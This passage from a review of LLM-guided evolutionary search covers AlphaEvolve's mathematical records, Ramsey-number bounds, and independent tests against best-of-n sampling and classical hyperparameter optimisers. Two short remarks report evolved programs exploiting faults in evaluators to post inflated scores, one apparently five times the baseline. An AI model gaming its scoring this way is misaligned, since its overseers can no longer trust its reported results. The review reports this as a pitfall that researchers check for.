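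Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who was an expert on the problem. They say that preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. Developing a good evaluator can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that other expert users spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Bérczi found several short runs more useful than one long run, because each short run exposed weaknesses in the test set or the scoring.

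### Problems that suit the method

AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises gradually as candidates improve. To find 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, Georgiev and colleagues scored each arrangement by how much its spheres overlapped, rather than as valid or invalid. They gave all spheres a radius of 1 and, for every pair whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart, added a penalty of 2 − d. An arrangement with a total penalty of 0.1 is then better than one with 0.2, although both are invalid. Once the penalty was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that an exact solution existed nearby.

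Bérczi also gave partial credit where complete successes were rare. Many of his problems don't depend on how the parts are labelled, so he tested each program on several relabelled copies of the same case and often counted only the worst result. Otherwise a program could score well by adapting to arbitrary labels. AlphaEvolve's programs also exploited faults in some evaluators, so a high score needed checking before it could count as a discovery.

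Georgiev and colleagues think the method is good at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find, because finding them takes the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also found it most effective on large families of related problems, since a heuristic that works well for packing one number of points often helps with another.

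This is a plausible reading of their results, but they chose the problems and the prompts, and most of the problems already had the form of a score to maximise. Bérczi's three case studies dealt with harder problems and led to explicit algorithms and conjectures, but not to proofs of the open problems.

### Ramsey numbers and what a record proves

Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, but a group of five may not. The *Ramsey number* R(r, s) is the smallest group size that guarantees r mutual acquaintances or s mutual strangers, so R(3, 3) = 6. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds for nine of these numbers. Five bounds rose by one: those for R(3, 13), R(3, 18), R(4, 13), R(4, 14) and R(4, 15). The other four rose by more: R(4, 16) from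 170 to 174, R(4, 18) from 205 to 209, R(4, 19) from 213 to 219, and R(4, 20) from 234 to 237.

A graph's points can represent people and its edges acquaintances. For R(4, 20), a graph is valid if it contains neither 4 mutual acquaintances nor 20 mutual strangers, and a single valid graph with 236 points is enough to prove the lower bound R(4, 20) ≥ 237. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for such graphs. Each program returns a valid graph and, if possible, a larger "prospect" that may not be valid. The score is the number of points in the valid graph, doubled if that number equals the record and quadrupled if it exceeds the record. The old record for R(4, 20) was 233 points, so valid graphs with 232, 233 and 234 points score 232, 466 and 936.

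The prospect adds a bonus of

½ × max(0, 1 − violations / expected violations)

where the expected number is that of a random graph of the same size. The bonus is at most half a point, so it never outweighs a single extra point in the valid graph, but it tells the search which of two equally large results is closer to the next size.

Earlier records mostly came from search algorithms that people had designed for a few cases each. Here one set-up produced all the algorithms, although each seems to work only for its own Ramsey number. For R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the LLM reproduced the known graphs from memory, without any search.

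None of these graphs shows that a larger one is impossible, and Yu (2026), in *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252*, soon found a larger one for R(4, 20). Yu places 251 points on a circle and connects two of them if the distance between them is on a list of 32 numbers. This raises the bound from AlphaEvolve's 237 to 252. The list replaces separate decisions about 31,375 pairs of points, the same advantage that FunSearch gets from short functions. AlphaEvolve's program for R(4, 20) had also started from circular graphs, but Yu used number theory to narrow the choice of distances to pools of 50 and then ran a conventional random search. The work is a preprint by a single author, who used the LLM Grok 4.6 for help with the literature, checking and drafting. But the full list is public, and the longest part of the check takes about a second and a half on a desktop computer.

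Lowering an upper bound on a Ramsey number means showing that no graph of a given size works, and examples cannot prove this. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) proves that R(6, 8) is at least 135 and R(8, 10) at least 345, using search code that an AI coding agent wrote under the author's guidance. The best upper bounds are much higher, at 423 and 4,402.

### Tests outside Google

Computer systems suit this method because researchers can run a new algorithm in a simulator and measure its speed or cost. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, tried it on 11 tasks at the University of California, Berkeley, mainly with OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20. The evolved programs beat the chosen baseline on nine tasks. On another, planning data transfers between clouds, the evolved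 program matched the best published cost. On the remaining task, compressing a neural network's weights, the evolved program needed similar storage but made the model's predictions 14.2% worse by the standard measure.

The most detailed case concerns *spot instances*, cloud computers that cost 60% to 90% less than regular ones but that the provider can take away at any time. A job has to finish by a deadline, and each change of machine causes a delay. The best published policy compares the job's progress with a steady pace. If the job falls behind, it uses whatever machine is available, including spot instances that may be taken away before they have done much work. OpenEvolve's policy tracks how stable spot instances have recently been, and waits if they look unreliable and there is enough time left. This policy saved 7% more on average than the published one, and up to 16.7% more in individual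 cases, while meeting every deadline. The search found it at iteration 389 of 400.

These results are useful and cost very little, but the evidence is weaker than for a Ramsey graph. A graph that passes the check is valid forever, whereas the evidence for a scheduling policy is only as good as the recorded data and the simulator. For the spot instances, the search used 30% of the recorded cases, and the final test on the full set appears to include them. Some baselines were also weak. No published policy existed for jobs spread over several regions, so the team adapted another policy as the baseline. Some reported gains are inconsistent. For an algorithm that distributes work among AI chips, the speed-up over a company's internal version is fivefold in the text but twofold in the summary table.

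Cheng and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on what the method can do, because different students ran the cases without systematic tuning. Their cost figures leave out the human work of specifying each problem, which took from a few hours to a few days. The experiments are independent of Google's AlphaEvolve team, but several relied mostly on Google's Gemini models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) adds some support. Its system, which also runs on openly available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

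### Google's reported uses

Google says that it uses AlphaEvolve widely in its own operations. When the system was new, the company's head of science told Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* that it had saved 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, lists many more applications:

- The error rate of a program that helps detect genetic variants fell by 30%.
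- A neural network for planning electricity grids found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%.
- Google's Spanner database wrote 20% less data relative to what users had asked it to store.
- The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year.

All of these figures are self-reported by Google or by customers it quotes. The announcement doesn't give the budgets, the number of attempts or the projects that failed, and Google has a commercial interest in the results. In July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced that any Google Cloud customer could use the system.

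The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. If FM Logistic's 10.4% refers to distance, the original routes added up to only about 144,000 kilometres a year. A rise from 14% to 88% may reflect the first version of the neural network as much as the search that improved it.

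## Whether search adds anything to repeated sampling

A search loop can set a record even if the loop itself contributes little. AlphaEvolve produces thousands of programs in a run, and an LLM that wrote thousands of programs independently for the same problem might find one just as good. A fair test checks whether a search loop finds a better candidate than best-of-n sampling with the same LLM, evaluator and budget.

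In principle, search could need far fewer attempts than repeated sampling, or no fewer. Suppose a good program needs three ideas, each building on the one before, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of adding the next one. An attempt from scratch succeeds with probability (1/20)³, or once in 8,000 attempts. If the score rises with each idea and the search loop keeps the improved program, each idea takes 20 attempts on average, so the loop needs about 60. But suppose the model can already write a complete solution once in 20 attempts. Then the loop has no partial solutions to improve, and including earlier programs in its prompts only makes each attempt use more compute.

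### Nine mathematical problems for $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI designed to find good programs with few evaluations. ShinkaEvolve keeps several separate populations, shows an LLM a parent program and others from an archive, rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, and divides its requests among several LLMs. It has tens of settings to tune.

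*Independent sampling* is best-of-n sampling of whole programs, with no search loop. In *conditioned sampling*, the model first writes 20 programs, and each prompt for the next 20 includes three programs from the previous batch with their scores. These three are picked at random from the programs that ran without an error, and the method starts again from scratch after ten batches. It never favours high-scoring programs, but the model sees the scores, so this is still a search loop, though a very simple one.

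The nine problems came from AlphaEvolve's white paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and used the same prompt, which contained little specialist knowledge. ShinkaEvolve produced 500 to 800 programs within that budget.

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
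| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
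| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. The table is therefore decent evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery adds little to a plain loop. It is much weaker evidence that a loop adds nothing to independent sampling, since conditioned sampling beat independent sampling on four problems and lost to it on two.

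The kissing number problem is the clearest exception to the simple methods' good results. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one, while both baselines reached 438. LLMs often answer this problem by writing out the positions directly, and their first answers don't extend known constructions. Gideoni and colleagues expected iterative methods to do better on such problems, but ShinkaEvolve reached only 402. AlphaEvolve's lead could come from its search method, expert knowledge in the set-up or a bigger budget. Google hasn't published the budget, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much higher than $20.

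The other main weakness is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Single runs can be very misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On the 26-circle problem, a single run of OpenEvolve reached 2.547 on average, while the best of 40 reached 2.623. On a task about planning data transfers between clouds, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three systems after one run, but the highest when each system kept the best of 40. Rerunning ShinkaEvolve might well have changed the outcome on a problem or two, in either direction.

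Careless use of ShinkaEvolve probably doesn't explain its results. Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, Risi works there, and ShinkaEvolve's lead author, Robert Lange, helped with the runs. The researchers also adjusted some of its settings because the defaults were not competitive with the baselines.

Prompts mattered a good deal. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circles includes the best known sum, 2.635, along with advice to put larger circles in the middle of the square and to try SLSQP, an optimisation routine. With that prompt, the system reached its published result in all three runs. With a prompt that only described the task, it did so in one run out of three. Six runs are weak evidence, but they are consistent with AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets, where hints helped a great deal. They also make ShinkaEvolve's claim to have overtaken AlphaEvolve in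 fewer than 150 evaluations harder to interpret, since the two systems did not start with the same advice.

A further test gave each method 24 hours for each of ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Gideoni and colleagues compared the results with those of AIDE, a system for evolving programs that was built for such competitions. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE on six of the ten. Independent sampling did so on three by the paper's count, but its table shows only two. Even independent sampling used some feedback in this test. Programs written in one go almost never ran, so the researchers had to let the model read the error messages and repair each program until it worked.

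### Changing the search space

All the methods ended at 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, which suggests that they reached the best value the formulation allowed. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Each must stay at or above zero beyond some distance from the origin, and the goal is to minimise the product of the two distances. AlphaEvolve's formulation builds f from a few standard polynomials, which leaves only three coefficients to choose.

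Gideoni and colleagues extended the sum, which had stopped at the third polynomial after the initial one, to the seventh. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the originals caused rounding errors at higher orders. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve had lowered the earlier record of 0.3523 by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by another 0.0039, about twenty times as much. The result is still well above 0.3102, which Georgiev and colleagues list as the best known value for this problem.

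No search method can find a function outside its search space. In this case people supplied the improvement by enlarging the space, and each of the three methods could find the best point in it. But a problem with a handful of unknowns is easy to search, so the choice of method could hardly have mattered. Independent sampling did fall behind on the circles and the Heilbronn triangles, which have 78 and 22 unknowns.

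Some builders of evolutionary systems have also found gains from changing how the problem is formulated. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets have the LLM evolve three functions instead of a complete program that outputs a solution: one creates a starting candidate, one improves a candidate locally, and one disturbs it. A fixed procedure then alternates between disturbing and improving, varying the strength of the disturbance on a schedule, so that it can escape local optima. The system found new best packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. After a person scaled up the evolved program, it also raised the bound for the second autocorrelation inequality from 0.96102 to 0.96258. These records support the idea that dividing the work between the LLM and a fixed procedure matters, but they can't show how much evolution added, because independent sampling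 could write the same three functions.

### Budgets counted in tokens

Most papers in this field compare methods by the number of programs each one produces. This favours search loops because it ignores prompt length. A loop's prompt includes the program to be changed and often several others, and these programs get longer during the run, whereas the prompt for an independent sample needs only the task description.

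Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference using logs from 600 runs with GPT-5 mini. The runs covered OpenEvolve, the adaptive system AdaEvolve, and EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs. One proposal from a loop used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore gives the loop about six times as many tokens. In the example with three ideas, the loop's 60 attempts would use as many tokens as roughly 340 independent ones, which is still far fewer than 8,000.

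The table shows how far the loops' best scores exceeded those of independent sampling. The range covers the three systems, and the last column gives results from the same test with a different LLM.

| Task | Lead with equal programs | Lead with equal tokens | Equal tokens, other LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Packing circles | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
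| Data transfers between clouds | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling requests to an LLM | 0% | 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolutionary search is often an accounting artefact, but their figures support a weaker claim. Counting tokens instead of programs lowered search's average lead from 9% to 7% with GPT-5 mini, and from 31% to 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest correction came from excluding programs that had exploited a fault in an evaluator, one of which had appeared to score five times as high as the baseline.

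A 4% lead can also be a large one. In the circle-packing problem, it is about the whole gap between the five-by-five grid with a small 26th circle, which scores 2.541, and the record of 2.636. If a loop that reaches the record leads by 4%, independent sampling has reached about 2.535, which is no better than the grid. Independent sampling reached 2.632 in the $20 experiment, but that experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro and let each program run for up to five minutes.

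The budgets also favoured independent sampling. Oved and colleagues had 8,000 independent samples per task, so they could compare the methods only up to the budget those samples used, about a fifth of what the loops used in total. The loops were still improving at that point, while the last doubling of independent samples had not raised the score on the circles and had raised it by at most 3.6% on the other tasks. The loops' lead would therefore probably have grown with a larger budget.

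These results suggest that how much a loop helps depends on both the problem and the model. With GPT-5 mini, editing a good program kept helping on the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On planning data transfers, the same loops added almost nothing with GPT-5 mini but more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

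A user can also combine independent sampling with search by dividing the budget among several shorter runs. A budget of 800 programs allows 800 runs of one step, one run of 800 steps, or anything in between. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues looked for the best division of such a budget when the task was scheduling requests to an LLM. EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best division without trying many.

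### Loops with very little machinery

If a loop does help, it may need to keep only the best program so far, as in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026). In each round, the LLM writes 64 or 512 edited versions of that program, and the best new version replaces it if it scores at least as high. The method has no archive, crossover or rule that rewards variety.

The comparison method also asks for edits, but always to the original program. Both prompts contain one program, so the two methods should be closer in token use than those in the experiments of Oved and colleagues, although Beck and colleagues matched the number of LLM answers rather than tokens. Over three runs per method, hill sampling clearly did better on the 26 circles. It also found the best result on Erdős's minimum overlap, although repeated sampling had a high average there. On sums and differences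 of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. Beck and colleagues used a different LLM for each problem, so it is impossible to tell whether the problem or the model caused these differences.

With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, hill sampling reached a sum of 2.635983 for the circles after 14 rounds of 512 edits, in under five hours on eight AI chips. Beck and colleagues call this a new state of the art, but it beats the best earlier published result by less than a hundred-millionth. The margin is less interesting than the fact that such a simple loop reached this level, even without the starting program and the expert advice. On Erdős's problem, however, removing the starting program gave the worst result of any variant. Beck and colleagues also tried adding variety, combining solutions, encouraging exploration and showing the model the results of running its code, but none of these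 additions proved necessary.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, reached a similar design from the opposite direction. They work on *automated heuristic design*, in which an LLM writes the decision rule inside a conventional algorithm, such as the rule that picks the next city on a route. Systems for this purpose often use a population and separate prompts for crossover and mutation. SimpleEvol has a single line of development:

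1. The LLM writes one new heuristic with a short description of the idea.
2. A program tests it and adds the score, the running time and any error messages to the conversation.
3. At regular intervals, the LLM condenses the history into notes about what worked and what failed. It keeps these notes and the best heuristic so far, and the older records disappear.

Zhu and colleagues compared SimpleEvol with FunSearch and with EoH and ReEvo, which are more elaborate, using ten LLMs and 820 heuristics per run. With GPT-5 mini, SimpleEvol's routes through 50 cities were 4.8% longer than the reference solution, compared with 5.5% for FunSearch, 6.8% for EoH and 8.0% for ReEvo.

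Their broader claim is that simpler systems gain more from stronger LLMs. To test it, they scored each system on how much of it people had designed, adding up its modules, its kinds of LLM call and the logarithm of its number of calls. They then plotted the inverse of the gap to the reference solution against each LLM's results on general benchmarks and measured the slope for each system. On the route problem, SimpleEvol had the steepest slope, at 2.19, followed by FunSearch at 1.82, EoH at 1.51 and ReEvo at 0.82, the reverse of their order by human design. But the comparison covers only four systems, and the researchers devised both the design score and the system that came out best. Using the inverse of the gap also favours systems that are already good, since halving a gap of 10% counts twice as much as halving a gap of 20%.

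An experiment that removed one component at a time provides more evidence about feedback. It used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and ran each version five times. The figures are gaps to the reference solution for problems with 50 cities or customers, so lower is better.

| Version of SimpleEvol | Single route | Delivery routes for several trips |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.0% | 3.1% |
| Without scores, running times and errors | 11.7% | 6.0% |
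| Without the condensed notes | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| Without the best heuristic so far | 14.6% | 11.5% |

Removing the best heuristic hurt performance most, which is consistent with the success of hill sampling. But Zhu and colleagues compared loops only with other loops. Each reduced version still had access to some of its history, so the table doesn't show how 820 independent samples would have performed.

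### When the best score is partly luck

A packing gets the same score every time it is evaluated, so the highest-scoring packing is the best one found. Many other scores are averages over a limited number of questions, and some candidates score well partly by chance. A method that keeps the highest-scoring candidate therefore tends to pick one whose score overstates its quality.

Gideoni and colleagues studied this with agent *scaffolds*, programs that organise several LLM calls to solve a problem. ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS and independent sampling each searched for a scaffold to solve questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with at most ten LLM calls per question. Each scaffold attempted the competition's 30 questions three times, giving 90 results. The researchers then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 competition.

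Independent sampling seemed to be the best of the three search methods, but the accuracy of all three winners dropped sharply on the new questions. They also did worse than a scaffold that needs no search, which asks the LLM the same question several times and takes a majority vote. When the researchers ran the winners ten more times on the 2024 questions, their accuracy was also lower than the searches had reported, which a harder 2025 competition would not explain. With the larger samples, independent sampling's lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared. The estimated probability that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of independent sampling's scaffold was 49%.

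A short calculation shows how large such an error can get. Suppose a search tries 50 scaffolds, each of which has a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each on 100 questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the middle, so the winner looks about 11 points too good. It scores 61% and is no better than the others. With 500 scaffolds the multiplier is 3.04 and the error rises to 15 points, so a method that tries more candidates will look better even if it finds nothing.

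The calculation assumes that the candidates are equally good and that errors are independent across candidates and questions. In practice, candidates usually face the same questions, and some are so easy or so hard that almost every candidate gets the same result, so scores vary less around their common average than the calculation assumes. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a majority vote of five answers needs more than 60 passes through the 30 questions to reduce its standard error to half a point. With three passes instead of 60, the error is √20 times as large, or 2.2 points. If the scaffolds' scores varied about that much, the best of 50 would still look about 5 points better than it is.

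If the candidates do differ in quality, the winner is probably better than average, but by much less than its score suggests. Let the true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the scores a standard error of σ, both following bell curves. For 50 candidates, the winner's score exceeds the average by about 2.25 × √(τ² + σ²), while its true accuracy exceeds the average by only

2.25 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

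With τ at 2 points and σ at 5, the winner appears to be 12.1 points above average but is really 1.7 points above it. The best candidate in the set is about 4.5 points above average, so the noise also makes the search miss more than half of the available gain.

The remedy is to score the finalists again on fresh data. In the example, the first round uses 50 × 100 = 5,000 answers. Scoring the top five on 400 new questions each takes another 2,000 answers and gives each score a standard error of 2.5 points. Scoring all 50 this way would take 20,000. The new scores are unaffected by luck in the first round, but picking the highest of the five introduces a smaller upward bias, up to about 3 points if they are equally good. An unbiased final score therefore needs another set of questions that wasn't used in either selection.

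Gideoni and colleagues used a procedure of this kind, giving every scaffold a quick test and those that looked competitive a longer one. With this procedure, independent sampling found a better scaffold, but that scaffold did only about as well on the 2025 competition as a majority vote of ten answers, which is a much simpler method.

### Why some models gain more from a loop

The large difference between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same tasks raises the question of what a model needs to benefit from feedback. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 LLMs in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, two each from route planning, prompt writing, finding equations that fit data, and bin packing. Each model attempted each task twice, with 30 generations of about ten candidates per run, for a total of about 72,000 candidates. For each task,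 all the models started from the same population. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several Llama models, so the ranking is out of date even if the pattern still holds.

The researchers first measured how well each model did without feedback by taking the best of 12 answers. Models that did well on this test also tended to do well by the end of the search, but there were many exceptions. On a common scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the tasks, GPT-4o had the best result without feedback, at 53.3, and finished the search at 77.4. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model started at 42.8 and finished at 81.6, the highest final score. Another Mistral model, Magistral Small, started slightly higher, at 44.3, but finished at only 70.4.

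The best predictor of the final result was the *breakthrough rate*, the share of steps at which the search beat its previous best score. It explained about twice as much of the variation in results as the model's ability without feedback. Novelty, measured as the distance between a candidate and the most similar earlier one, explained almost none of it. Successful runs made many small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space, while unsuccessful runs kept moving between regions. Novel candidates made a breakthrough more likely only if the search had already narrowed.

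The breakthrough rate is a partly circular explanation of the final score. All runs on a task begin with the same population, and the final score is the starting score plus all the improvements, so runs with more improvements can be expected to end higher. A less circular measure is how often a new candidate beats the parents in the model's prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that ability without feedback and the size of the edits together explained 20% of the variation in final results. Adding how often candidates beat their parents raised the figure to 37%, and the other two factors were then no longer significant.

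Frequent improvement matters so much in a comparison with independent sampling because independent samples beat the best so far less and less often. If candidates are independent and ties don't occur, the chance that the nth one is the best so far is exactly 1/n, however good the model is. The expected number of new records in 300 draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/300, or about 6.3, with only about one of them expected after the first hundred draws. A better model reaches higher scores, but its expected number of records is the same. A search loop doesn't have this limit if the model can reliably improve a program that is already good. If the model can't, the loop uses longer prompts for little gain.

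To test whether refinement causes good results, Zhang and colleagues paired a strong refiner with a weak one that did about equally well without feedback, and let the weak one write a growing share of the candidates. On bin packing and on finding a route through 60 cities, results worsened steadily as that share grew. On prompt writing, the effect was smaller and less consistent. As the researchers acknowledge, though, swapping models changes more than the ability to refine. The study also compared 12 answers without feedback with runs of about 300 candidates, so it doesn't show how many of the 15 models would have beaten their own independent samples if both methods had produced the same number of candidates.

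## Language models against classical optimisers

An LLM search loop is justified only if it beats both best-of-n sampling, which uses an LLM without the loop, and classical optimisers, which search without an LLM. Most tests against classical optimisers involve *hyperparameters*, the settings a person chooses before a learning algorithm runs, such as the size of a neural network or the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent). Each evaluation requires training a model and measuring its error, so the optimiser gets few evaluations. LLMs ought to have an advantage here, because their training data includes much advice about which settings work.

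### Choosing settings within fixed ranges

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with classical optimisers on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an LLM agent edits the code that trains a small language model. They extracted 14 settings from this code and gave each a fixed range. Every trial trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes, and each method had three runs with 24 hours of training time per run. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Every method started from Karpathy's own settings, which score about 0.991. A trial that runs out of memory crashes within 30 seconds and scores 100.

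The classical methods included CMA-ES, random search, TPE and SMAC. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) sorts past trials into good and bad ones and proposes settings that are common among the good ones and rare among the bad. SMAC is a form of Bayesian optimisation that predicts scores with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) instead of a Gaussian process.

LLAMBO, a method from 2024, also keeps the structure of Bayesian optimisation but uses an LLM to make the predictions. The LLM reads earlier settings and their scores as text and estimates how well untried settings would score. An ordinary formula then uses these estimates to choose which settings to try next. Ferreira and colleagues tested one version that follows the original paper and another from the software library OptunaHub. In a simpler method, the LLM reads the history and proposes the next settings directly.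 The LLM in this table is Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters.

| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, OptunaHub version | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Direct proposals by the LLM | 0.9904 | 1% |

The three classical methods that learn from scores ranked highest. Two of the three LLM methods did worse than random search, and the third, the original LLAMBO, beat it by less than the variation between LLAMBO's own runs.

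Ferreira and colleagues see the memory failures as a sign that the LLM did not learn from its history. Random search crashed in 56% of its trials, so more than half of the search space is unusable. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid most of that region, while the original LLAMBO, which received its failed trials as input, still crashed almost half the time. The OptunaHub version is weaker evidence because it leaves out failed trials when prompting the LLM for predictions. The direct proposals rarely crashed, but only because the LLM hardly moved away from Karpathy's settings. With each setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average distance between consecutive trials was 0.057 for the LLM and 0.413 for TPE.

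These results may depend heavily on the model used. Qwen3.5 27B is small by current standards, and it ran with its reasoning mode off. Frontier models were tested only on code editing and in a hybrid, so the study can't show whether they would also lose to classical optimisers within fixed ranges.

An LLM might still help at the start of a search, when a classical method has few scores to learn from. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using eight standard tabular datasets with five random splits of each. Each candidate was one of four types of classifier with its settings. The LLM, Claude Haiku, read a description of the data and the results so far, then proposed the next candidate. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy (accuracy on parts of the training data held back in turn) after a given number of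 evaluations.

| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 86.3% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| LLM | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |

The first candidate in the LLM's column is a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees, which the loop scores before calling the model, as earlier systems of this type did. The classical methods began without a default, so the LLM's apparent starting lead of two to five points did not come from its own proposals.

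Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default first trial to separate the default's effect from the LLM's contribution. This control is exact because random draws don't depend on earlier scores, so the later trials would have been the same anyway. The LLM's lead shrank to 0.20 points after two evaluations and was gone after five. After twelve, random search was 0.37 points ahead. Starting from the default would have changed the later proposals of TPE and Bayesian optimisation, so the researchers could only estimate its effect on those methods. The estimates put TPE 0.60 points and Bayesian optimisation 0.48 points ahead of the LLM after twelve evaluations. On held-out test data, the LLM's choices were no more accurate than the default.

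On seven of the eight datasets, the choice of optimiser made little difference to test accuracy. The exception was "vehicle", where random search reached 82.4% and TPE 81.4%, while the LLM stayed at 73.3%, about the same as the default. Even with 40 evaluations, the LLM kept proposing reasonable-looking settings and never found the region with higher accuracy.

That failure depends on the model. When the researchers repeated the test with seven LLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82.0% on the vehicle data, while GPT-5-chat reached only 75.1%. Across all eight datasets, Sonnet 4.6 had a cross-validation accuracy of 89.9% after six proposals, compared with an estimated 89.7% for TPE after twelve evaluations, including the default. The study's main conclusion, that an LLM isn't worth paying for on such problems, therefore holds for Haiku but is doubtful for the two strongest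 models. But their advantage over the other LLMs in test accuracy comes entirely from the vehicle data, and one dataset isn't enough to settle the question.

### Greedy search

Haiku's tendency to stay close to a known good candidate also appears in the tests by Redko and colleagues, which contained nothing the LLM could recognise. They compared the plain LLM with CMA-ES and two other methods. One was Centaur, Ferreira and colleagues' hybrid of an LLM and CMA-ES. The other was a tree search, which stores the LLM's proposals as branches, picks a branch that is promising or little explored, and asks the LLM to continue from there. The table shows the number of problems on which the plain LLM did better than each method within 50 trials, averaged over the three open models they tested.

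| Problems | Against CMA-ES | Against Centaur | Against tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions, two variables | 82 | 81 | 87 |
| 100 physical systems, two variables | 40 | 33 | 54 |
| 48 standard test problems, two variables | 26 | 23 | 29 |
| 48 standard test problems, five variables | 13 | 10 | 25 |

To measure how widely each method searched, Redko and colleagues took the average position of all its trials and found the distance r from there to the farthest trial. In two dimensions, coverage is the area of a circle with that radius, divided by the area of the search space:

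coverage = πr² / area

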